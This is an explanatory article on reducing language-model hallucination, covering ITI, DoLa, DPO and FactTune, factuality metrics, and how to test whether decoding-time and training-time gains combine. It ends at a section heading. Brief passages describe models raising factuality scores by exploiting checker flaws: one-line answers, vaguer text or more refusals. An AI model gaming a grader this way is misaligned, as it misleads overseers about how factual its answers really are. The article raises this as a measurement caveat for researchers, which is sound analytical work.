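# Decoding-time and training-time methods for reducing hallucination in language models: do their gains combine?

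## Two places to intervene, and what it means for gains to combine

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its sentences are equally fluent whether their content is right or wrong, and researchers call fluent but wrong output hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the term for well-formed text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

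Developers can reduce hallucination during training or during decoding. Training-time methods change the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses it. Decoding-time methods act while the model generates text and don't change the weights. A developer can use both, and might hope that a method that gains eight points and one that gains twelve will together gain twenty. Experiments can test whether they do, but the question first requires some vocabulary, two measures of factuality and a definition of "add".

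### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a network that transforms each position separately. The intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model runs.

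After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which amounts to a temperature of zero. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that the same question can get different answers.

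Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and only two tokens matter: Sydney with a logit of 2.0 and Canberra with 1.5. At temperature 1, sampling picks Sydney 62% of the time and Canberra, the correct answer, 38% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks Sydney. Adding 0.6 to Canberra's logit during generation would make greedy decoding pick Canberra without changing the model's weights. Training could produce the same result by changing the weights.

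Decoding-time methods can act on activations, token scores or finished text. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) rescores tokens by comparing an earlier layer with the last. Other methods work on finished text, for example by sampling several answers and keeping the one that agrees best with the rest.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training that produce the weights: pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. SFT then trains it on pairs of instructions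 and good responses. In RLHF, people rank alternative responses, a separate preference model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate preference model. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training, and a developer can use either to train for factuality by preferring the more accurate response.

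An instruction-tuned model is one that has gone through SFT, usually followed by preference training. Chatbots are instruction-tuned, so a decoding-time gain on a base model does not show how much the same method would help the models people use.

### Errors of ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Huang and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the user's instruction or a supplied document. The methods discussed here mostly target factual errors. These have at least two causes, and the cause of an error affects whether a given method can repair it.

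Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three models of seven to nine billion parameters each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared all six times and as unknown if it never appeared, and they set aside the cases in between. They then repeated the known questions under altered prompts, ranging from a plain request for factual answers to a context with planted mistakes, and the models got 4% to 24% of them wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using "confabulation" for cases where the knowledge is absent or inaccessible and "semantic illusion" for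 wrong answers to questions the model can otherwise answer correctly.

In the largest models, missing knowledge may be a smaller part of the problem than failure to recall what is stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning ("thinking"). The standard for recall is strict, since a model must answer four questions correctly, including two that give the object of the fact and ask for its subject. Still, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, so a good part of the failure was in accessing stored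 facts.

A decoding-time method that uses only the model's own activations or probabilities can bring out an answer stored in the weights. It cannot supply a fact that the weights do not hold, and at best can make the model decline to answer. Preference training on a model's own answers has nearly the same limits. Both kinds of method therefore mostly correct errors that the model makes despite knowing the answer, though they need not correct the same ones.

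### Factual precision, and how saying less raises it

For long answers the standard measure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

and the model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it did not decline. A biography with 20 claims, 13 of which Wikipedia supports, scores 65%. Human checkers gave ChatGPT, in its early 2023 version, 58.3%.

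Human checking cost about four dollars per answer, so most later work relies on automatic checkers. For each of the three models with human scores, the best automatic version came within two points of the human average. Automatic verdicts on individual claims are much less reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, cite a test in which a GPT-4 checker with Google search reached an F1 of only 0.63 at spotting false claims, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Scores also depend on the evidence used. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that give long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The difference between two papers' scores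 is therefore unreliable if they used different checkers.

A more serious problem with precision is that a model can raise it by saying less. Min and colleagues found that claims late in an answer are less accurate than early ones. A hypothetical answer of 30 claims, with eight of the first ten correct and eight of the remaining twenty, has a precision of 16/30, or 53%. If the model stops after the tenth claim, precision rises to 80%, even though the model has learned no new facts and the reader gets eight fewer correct claims.

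Training can raise precision while leaving answers with less information. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of its own sampled answers. Average precision over six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they compared five training methods. The method with the highest biography precision (37.4%, against 35.1% for the starting model) produced 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12.0 for the starting model. Vaguer answers can also raise precision. Human raters in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) judged the biographies from one factuality-tuned model vaguer overall than those from the baseline.

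A similar effect occurs on short questions when a model declines to answer. In the same retest by Amatya and colleagues, a method called FLAME raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model also declined 85.1% of the questions, up from 81.2%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

A precision figure should therefore be reported with the number of supported claims and the refusal rate, as Min and colleagues recommended. A real improvement produces more correct facts at the same precision. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) reports this result for a model trained to drop its least certain details and keep the rest. The additional figures matter even more when methods are combined, because if the training and decoding methods both shorten answers, their precision gains could add up while the reader learns less.

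### TruthfulQA and its several scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and a true answer is that it breaks. In the generation task, the model writes an answer, and a human or a trained judge model marks it separately for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts, and a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on truthfulness. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21%. Humans scored 94% and 87%.

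In Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice task, the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each ready-made answer, and the model writes nothing. MC1 gives credit when the single correct answer gets the highest probability, while MC2 measures the share of probability that falls on the true answers. A decoding-time method can improve these scores by shifting probability among the ready-made answers, even if the answer the model would write stays the same. A method that selects among finished samples has no natural multiple-choice score.

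The multiple-choice format can also give away answers. Many later testers showed the model all the options at once, and since some wrong options paraphrase each other, a model can rule them out without knowing the answer. In January 2025 the benchmark's makers, in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, recommended a version with one right and one wrong option. They found that models scored similarly on the old and new versions and concluded that past results are probably valid. The two-option version still contains clues to the right answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, chiefly how many negations it contains. Without access to the question, it picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

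That result suggests a risk that any method fitted to TruthfulQA answers could learn the style of true answers along with their truth, though it does not prove that language models use the shortcut. If a training method and a decoding method both learned the style, their gains would overlap for a reason that has little to do with facts.

### Four cells and one difference

To find out whether gains combine, an experimenter needs four scores from the same starting model, on the same questions, with the same checker. Here is an invented set, in percent correct:

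| | Without the training-time method | With the training-time method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 50 | 62 |
| Decoding-time method | 58 | 66 |

Write S₀ for the score with neither method, S_D for decoding alone, S_T for training alone and S_DT for both. The interaction is

I = (S_DT − S_T) − (S_D − S₀)

or in words, the decoding-time gain on the trained model minus the same method's gain on the untrained one. In the example this is (66 − 62) − (58 − 50) = −4 points. Full addition would have given 70%, and the combination reached 66%. Calculating it the other way round, as the training gain with the decoding method minus the training gain without it, gives 8 − 12, again −4.

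Combining the methods can still be worthwhile when the interaction is negative. Here the cell with both methods is the best of the four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would use both. If the interaction were −8, the decoding method would add nothing to the trained model, and below −8 it would reduce its accuracy.

An experiment that leaves out a cell can't show how well the gains combine. With only the scores of 50 and 66, it shows a joint gain of 16 points but not how much each method contributed. With only the 62 and the 66, it shows that the decoding method still helps after training, but not how much training reduced the method's benefit.

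The interaction is also harder to measure than either gain because it includes the sampling error of all four cells. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, a cell scoring near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the four cells were independent, the interaction's standard error would be twice that, giving a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Using the same questions in every cell usually narrows the interval, by an amount that depends on how often the answers change together. Even so, a single run could easily fail to distinguish an interaction of −4 points from zero.

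### Adding on which scale?

In a second invented set of results, 50% of answers are correct with neither method, 60% with decoding alone, 70% with training alone and 80% with both. The decoding method adds ten points with or without the training method, so the interaction is zero and the gains add exactly.

Measured by the share of errors it removes, the decoding method works better after training. Alone, it cuts the error rate from 50% to 40%, which removes a fifth of the errors. On the trained model, it cuts the rate from 30% to 20%, which removes a third of them. Gains can also be measured in odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. This is the natural scale if each method raises the logit of the right answer relative to a wrong one by a fixed amount.

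| Scale | Rule for "no interaction" | Predicted score with both | Observed 80% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Gains add | 80% | exactly as predicted |
| Error ratio | Remaining shares of error multiply | 76% | better than predicted |
| Odds | Odds ratios multiply | 77.8% | better than predicted |

A claim that two gains "add" is ambiguous unless it specifies the scale, and none of these scales is the correct one. Percentage points count the falsehoods avoided per hundred answers, which is what a user notices. Error ratios suit the assumption that each method catches a fixed share of the errors that reach it.

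The disagreement has limits, however. Let E be the error rate with neither method, and a and b the two separate gains in points. Addition in points predicts a combined error rate of E − a − b. Multiplying the error ratios predicts

E × (1 − a/E) × (1 − b/E) = E − a − b + ab/E

which is higher by ab/E, here 10 × 20 / 50 = 4 points. A combined score above 80% would thus beat both predictions, and a score below 76% would fall short of both. Only between them does the verdict depend on the scale. In the earlier example, with gains of 8 and 12 points, the two predictions are 70% and about 68%, so the observed 66% is less than additive either way.

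The gap grows as models improve. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, one method raises that to 96%, and another raises it to 97%. The two gains cannot add in points, because the total would be 103%. Even if the methods together remove every error, their interaction is −3 points, and it is lower if any errors remain.

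## How ITI and DoLa change a model's output at inference

Inference-time intervention (ITI) and DoLa, both from 2023, address cases where a model writes a wrong answer even though its activations contain the right one. ITI changes the activations before the model computes its logits, while DoLa rescores the tokens without changing the activations. In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "decoding" only for methods like DoLa that work on the output probabilities, and class ITI as "latent space manipulation".

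### ITI: a constant shift in selected attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed ITI on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, 1,024 heads in all. Each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position in the text, and the model computes its logits from the final version. Each head gathers information from the text so far into a short vector, 128 numbers in LLaMA-7B. A matrix then converts that vector to the length of the stream so it can be added. ITI changes the short vector before this conversion.

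ITI needs answers already labeled true or false. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which lists several true and several false answers for each question, and obtained 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through the model and recorded each attention head's output vector at the last token, where the head can draw on the whole answer.

On these recordings they trained one probe per head, a small classifier that estimates the chance that the answer is true:

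p = sigmoid(θ · a)

In this formula, a is the head's vector and θ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the sigmoid function maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Each probe was trained on four fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, while the best, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy.

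Li and colleagues report a 40-percentage-point gap between the accuracy of probes trained on LLaMA-7B's activations and how often the model itself answered correctly. The comparison favors the probes, because judging a finished answer is easier than writing one, and a probe that guessed would be right about half the time. The probes may also have learned to detect the style of TruthfulQA's true answers, such as their use of negation, and not only whether they are true.

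ITI keeps the K heads whose probes scored highest on the test pairs. The main experiments used K = 48, less than 5% of the model's heads.

ITI pushes each selected head's activations in a chosen direction. Li and colleagues got better results using the difference of means as that direction than using the probe's weights θ. The difference of means is the head's average vector over the true answers minus its average over the false ones. The two directions can differ a good deal when a head's activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to truth, because a classifier tilts its boundary to avoid that noise and the difference of means makes no such adjustment. Li and colleagues infer that the direction that best predicts truth may not be the best one for making the model's answers true.

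During generation, the update of the residual stream x in layer l becomes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ (aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

where the sum runs over the layer's heads. (The formula leaves out the second network in each layer, which ITI doesn't touch.) Qₕ is the matrix that converts a head's vector to the length of the stream, and aₕ is what the head would have produced anyway. θₕ now stands for the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and is zero for every head outside the top K. σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so that heads with naturally large activations get a proportionately large push. The strength α is the same for all heads.

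In a made-up example, a head outputs two numbers, which average (1.0, 0.4) over true answers and (0.4, −0.4) over false answers. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. If σ is 0.1 and α is 15, ITI adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) to the head's output.

The model repeats this addition for each token it generates, and the shift is the same for every question. ITI works with both greedy decoding and sampling because it changes the logits, not the rule for choosing a token from them.

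### What happens when the shift is too strong

Li and colleagues chose K and α by trying a range of values on 81 TruthfulQA questions, since they had no theory for choosing them. They settled on K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15, which shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations.

The model tolerates large shifts to its attention heads surprisingly well. Shifting the heads' activations by twenty standard deviations in random directions barely changed the output. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered next-token predictions was only 0.02. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and is zero when they are identical. A shift of the same strength along the difference of means gave 0.27. These results suggest that disturbing any one head does little harm, and that the effect comes from many heads pushing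 towards the same behaviour.

Selecting whole heads seems to matter. Inference-Time Intervention also reports a test that shifted the same number of individual activations, chosen from across the network by their weight in one large probe. At its best strength, this version distorted the model's predictions far more than shifting whole heads did, with a KL divergence of 1.95.

As α increases, the combined score for truthful and informative answers first rises and then falls. The model increasingly replies "I have no comment", which raises only the truthfulness score. The prompt instructs the model to give exactly that reply unless it is completely certain, and shows an example. A strong shift may therefore raise truthfulness partly by making the model more willing to decline. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user, who can raise it when false answers are harmful and lower it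 when helpfulness matters more.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why a stronger shift is not always better. They analysed a simplified model in which the shift is also a difference of means. Their results carry over to ITI only by analogy, because the shift applies to the model's whole internal representation and not to single heads. They proved that as the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so there is a useful range of strengths where related tokens are gaining probability and unrelated ones are losing it. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on the few tokens that the shift favours most. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

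In the same analysis, the position of the peak depends on the context, so a strength that suits one question can be too weak or too strong for the next. This is a drawback for a method that uses one α everywhere. Large shifts also risk moving activations outside the range that the model normally produces, and the later layers then turn these activations into worse text (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, 2026).

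### DoLa: comparing the last layer with an earlier one

DoLa relies on how the model's prediction changes across its layers, without a representation of truth to steer towards. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Washington State. Seattle is a plausible answer at every layer, while the probability of Olympia, the correct answer, rises in the later layers. A method that gives more weight to answers whose probability rises can pick Olympia even if Seattle is still more probable at the final layer.

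To measure how token probabilities rise across layers, DoLa needs probabilities from the middle of the network. Normally, only the last layer's output passes through the vocabulary head, which turns activations into logits. DoLa also applies this head to earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there, a technique known as early exit or the logit lens. The resulting probabilities are q_N at the last layer, N, and q_j at an earlier layer, j.

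The second step selects the earlier layer, afresh for every token. DoLa picks the layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer, on the reasoning that the model must have added something important after it. The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) over all tokens, the same KL divergence as before. Averaging the two distributions first makes the measure symmetric and keeps it finite.

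DoLa searches only some of a model's layers. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into two to four blocks, chose one block per task with a validation set, and considered only the even-numbered layers in it. For LLaMA-7B, the blocks were layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31. The later block worked better for short factual answers, and the earlier one for long passages and step-by-step reasoning.

The third step scores each token by the logarithm of its gain:

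F(x) = log ( q_N(x) / q_M(x) ) if q_N(x) ≥ α · max q_N, and −∞ otherwise

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The α in this formula sets a plausibility cut-off and is unrelated to ITI's strength. At its usual value of 0.1, it removes every token with less than a tenth of the leading token's probability. Both the ratio and the cut-off come from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" one. DoLa uses an early layer in place of the amateur, so it needs only one model.

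Chuang and colleagues also found that DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so they added a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. This penalty is a second change to decoding, so comparisons with ordinary decoding need to account for it.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the model has to complete "The capital of Washington State is" and only the tokens Seattle, Olympia and Tumwater (a small city next to Olympia) matter. The candidate early layers are 16 and 24. All the numbers are invented.

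| | Seattle | Olympia | Tumwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Layer 24 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Layer 16 | 85% | 14.9% | 0.1% |
| Last layer divided by layer 16 | 0.65 | 2.82 | 30 |
| Logarithm of that ratio | −0.44 | 1.04 | 3.40 |
| Probability under DoLa | 19% | 81% | 0% |

Greedy decoding would choose Seattle. DoLa selects layer 16 for the contrast because its divergence from the last layer is 0.058, compared with 0.005 for layer 24. It then eliminates Tumwater, whose probability is below the cut-off of 5.5%, a tenth of Seattle's 55%. Olympia's probability has nearly tripled since layer 16, while Seattle's has fallen by a third, so DoLa picks Olympia.

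The table also shows why the cut-off is necessary. Tumwater's probability rose thirtyfold but was still very small, and without the cut-off the token would have received 90% of the probability. Ratios between tiny probabilities are unstable, and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that could get the highest score this way.

The cut-off also matters for easy tokens. When the model settles on a word in an early layer, that word's probability hardly changes between layers and its log ratio is close to zero. An implausible token whose probability rises between layers could then score higher, so the cut-off removes such tokens. With a cut-off of 0.1, if the leading token has more than 10/11 of the probability (about 91%), no other token passes, and DoLa must choose the same token as greedy decoding. If training makes a model more confident, DoLa can therefore change fewer tokens.

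DoLa can also make an answer worse, because it favors any token whose probability rises between the earlier layer and the last. If layer 16 had given Seattle 40% and Olympia 59%, and the last layer's probabilities were unchanged, Seattle's ratio would be 1.38 and Olympia's 0.71, so DoLa would strengthen Seattle, the wrong answer.

DoLa also doesn't help when the early layer gives every token the same probability, because dividing by q_M then leaves the last layer's ranking unchanged. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly probability is spread, on 1,000 trivia questions. The early layers that DoLa selected averaged 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. A perfectly even spread over this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give 11.76.

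### What each method assumes about where truth is stored

ITI assumes that truth corresponds to a direction in activation space, that a small share of attention heads carries it, and that the direction is roughly the same across topics. Li and colleagues' measurements only partly support these assumptions. A second probe, constrained to be orthogonal to the first, still did better than chance, so truth occupies several dimensions and a single direction captures only some of it. They also show that the activations for true and false answers overlap heavily even in the best head.

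DoLa is based on the assumption that a model's early layers determine what is grammatical and generally plausible, while later layers add factual information. Chuang and colleagues checked this on LLaMA-7B, using news text with labelled names. They looked for the layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's. This was layer 0, the raw input, for 76% of ordinary words but only 36% of names. For more than half of the names, it was layer 20 or later. The model's predictions of names were therefore still changing near the end, but this doesn't establish that the late changes make the predictions more accurate.

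Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the assumption more directly by tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers across the layers of several models. Both stayed low for most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer. If right and wrong answers emerge together, comparing against an earlier layer does little to distinguish them. This is a stronger objection than the flat distributions in Llama-3.1, because choosing a better early layer might fix the flatness but can't separate two tokens whose probabilities rise together.

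In their work on ITI, Li and colleagues found that probes could best tell true answers from false ones in the early and middle layers, whereas DoLa depends on late layers. These findings are compatible, because the probes are applied after the model has processed a complete answer, while DoLa operates as the model chooses its next word. But they suggest that the two methods use different signals, and so might correct different errors.

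ITI and DoLa cannot supply facts that a model lacks, so they depend on the model having learned enough facts already. Chuang and colleagues saw no benefit from DoLa in GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters. They conjectured that a small model learns too few facts for its layers to differ usefully.

### Data, running cost and access

ITI needs labeled data, but Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 samples are enough to locate useful heads and directions, and that more data soon stops helping. The directions are specific to one model, and Li and colleagues estimated new ones for each fine-tuned version of LLaMA to which they applied ITI.

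DoLa computes its scores without answers labeled true or false. Choosing the block of layers does require a validation set with known answers, but takes only two to four trial runs. Chuang and colleagues had no such set for their test of open-ended chat, so they reused the block they had chosen for mathematics problems.

At run time ITI is almost free. However many heads it shifts, the pushes add up to one fixed vector per layer, which a developer can even store permanently in the model's weights. DoLa has to convert each candidate layer into probabilities over the whole vocabulary and compare them all with the last. Estimates of the cost vary:

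- Chuang and colleagues measured 1% to 8% more time per token on four sizes of LLaMA, and a negligible increase in memory.
- Yu and colleagues measured a drop from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second, which is 16% more time per token.
- Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, measured 24% more time per question on LLaMA-7B.

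Even the highest figure is small next to the cost of generating several complete answers and choosing among them.

Access to the model's internals is a bigger practical obstacle. ITI must change the model's activations while it runs. The implementation in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) does this just before the output matrix of each attention layer. DoLa only reads activations, but it also needs the vocabulary head and control over how each token is chosen. Neither method works through a commercial service that returns only text, so outside researchers can test them only on models with downloadable weights.

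Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, had to rewrite DoLa because the official code depends on a modified older library that can't run Llama 3's form of attention. Two papers that report results for "DoLa" may therefore have run different code.

### How later variants changed the recipe

Several variants of ITI change how it selects heads or when it shifts their activations. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which can recognise patterns that no single direction captures. It also averages each head's activations over the last few tokens of an answer instead of using only the final one. With these probes, the researchers found truth-related information spread across many more heads. Larger probe networks did worse, probably because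 they overfitted the roughly 800 training examples. The method uses the non-linear probes only to select heads, and still shifts the activations by a fixed vector.

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) replaces the constant shift with a check at each step and corrects the heads only when the model appears to be going wrong, which should avoid damaging answers that were already right. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* addresses the damage from strong shifts in general. It trains a second model on normal activations and uses it to bring shifted ones back into the normal range while preserving their intended meaning.

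Variants of DoLa mostly replace the early layer or the rule for choosing it. Sakai and colleagues found the original rule less flexible than it looks, because on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B it chose layer 16, the earliest one available, more than 80% of the time. They proposed choosing the layer by its attention pattern, meaning how strongly it draws on each earlier token. One version selects the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the last layer's, but it also usually chose layer 16. Another selects the layer whose attention is most concentrated on a few tokens, and its choices ranged from layer 22 to layer 30. Both keep the original scoring formula and cut-off.

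Yu and colleagues' PruneCD addresses the flat early distributions by skipping a few layers and running the rest, so that the weakened model keeps the final layers that sharpen a prediction. Its average entropy was 2.27, much closer to the full model's 1.37, and on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matched the full model's, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early exit. However, PruneCD again needs labelled data, because it finds the layers to skip by removing them one at a time and checking which removals most reduce the model's TruthfulQA score.

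*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) adapts DoLa to T5, an older type of model with separate parts for reading and writing. The adapted formula keeps the last layer's logits and adds the difference between layers multiplied by an adjustable factor, so a user can adjust the strength of the contrast or turn it off. The original DoLa ranks the surviving tokens by the difference alone. According to the paper, T5's intermediate layers may not yield coherent token probabilities when read through the vocabulary head.

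## How preference training makes a model more factual

Preference training makes better answers to a prompt more probable and worse ones less probable. Whether this makes the model more factual depends on what counts as better.

### The reward objective and the DPO loss

Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, where θ stands for the weights that training changes. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and a reward r(x, y) scores each answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, start from the standard objective, which is to maximise

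average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The average is over prompts and the model's own sampled answers. The KL penalty grows as the model's answers move away from the original model's, and β sets its strength. Without this penalty, a model can get a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. For example, it can score well on an automatic fact-checker by giving one-line answers, which contain few claims that could be wrong.

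If the model is flexible enough, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, the model named Sydney as Australia's capital 62% of the time and Canberra 38%. Suppose the correct answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies Canberra's odds by e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 82%. For a one-token answer like this, the effect is the same as adding 2 to Canberra's logit. An answer that starts with almost no probability stays improbable unless β is very small, so training mostly redistributes probability among answers the model could already give.

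DPO reaches the same solution from pairs of answers. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer y_w to answer y_l is σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ is the sigmoid function. Rearranging the solution above expresses each reward as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the DPO loss, which training minimises on average over all pairs:

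L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between them, and it falls as the preferred answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. It can therefore fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

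Small changes in the probability of each token add up to a large gap. With β at 0.1, the formula gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning once the gap reaches about 22. If each answer has 200 tokens, training can produce that gap by raising the probability of every token in the preferred answer by about 6% and lowering the probability of every token in the other by about 5%.

### How FactTune builds its pairs

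Tian and colleagues' FactTune method produces preference pairs without human raters. They used Llama-1-7B at temperature 1 to sample ten short biographies for each of 288 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic claims, and one of two procedures then scored the claims.

FactTune-FS uses FActScore, with a small Llama model trained for fact-checking to compare each claim with Wikipedia.

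FactTune-MC (for maximum confidence) needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as when Yo-Yo Ma was born, and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The procedure groups answers that mean the same thing, scores the claim by the largest group's share of the answers, and averages these scores over the biography. This relies on the model being calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims with 70% confidence should be true. A variant called expected confidence adds up the squares of all the groups' shares. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, maximum confidence gives 0.7 and expected confidence gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

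Tian and colleagues then formed every pair of biographies of the same person, 45 per person, and marked the one with the higher score as preferred. They dropped ties, which left at most 12,960 pairs. A second dataset covers 150 medical conditions, with six questions on each and six answers per question, for at most 13,500 pairs. They first trained the model on all the sampled answers with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

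The two scores can rank the same pair differently. In this invented example, biography A of Yo-Yo Ma contains three claims and biography B contains four.

| Claim | Biography | Does Wikipedia support it? | Largest group among 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the cello | A and B | Yes | 20 (cello) |
| Born in Paris | A and B | Yes | 16 (Paris) |
| Born in 1953 | A | No | 14 (1955) |
| Born in 1955 | B | Yes | 14 (1955) |
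| Studied at Harvard | B | Yes | 9 (Harvard) |

FactTune-FS gives A a score of 2/3 and B a score of 1, so DPO trains the model to prefer B. FactTune-MC gives A (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.83 and B (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.74, so DPO trains the model to prefer A, the biography with the error. FactTune-MC assigns a confidence score to the question each claim answers, so the wrong year gets the same score as the right one, while the uncertain university lowers B's average. FactTune-MC therefore trains a model to keep to subjects it is sure about. Both versions increased the share of facts in the biographies that were correct, but biographies from the models trained with FactTune-MC also contained fewer correct facts.

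### Why ordinary preference training can add errors

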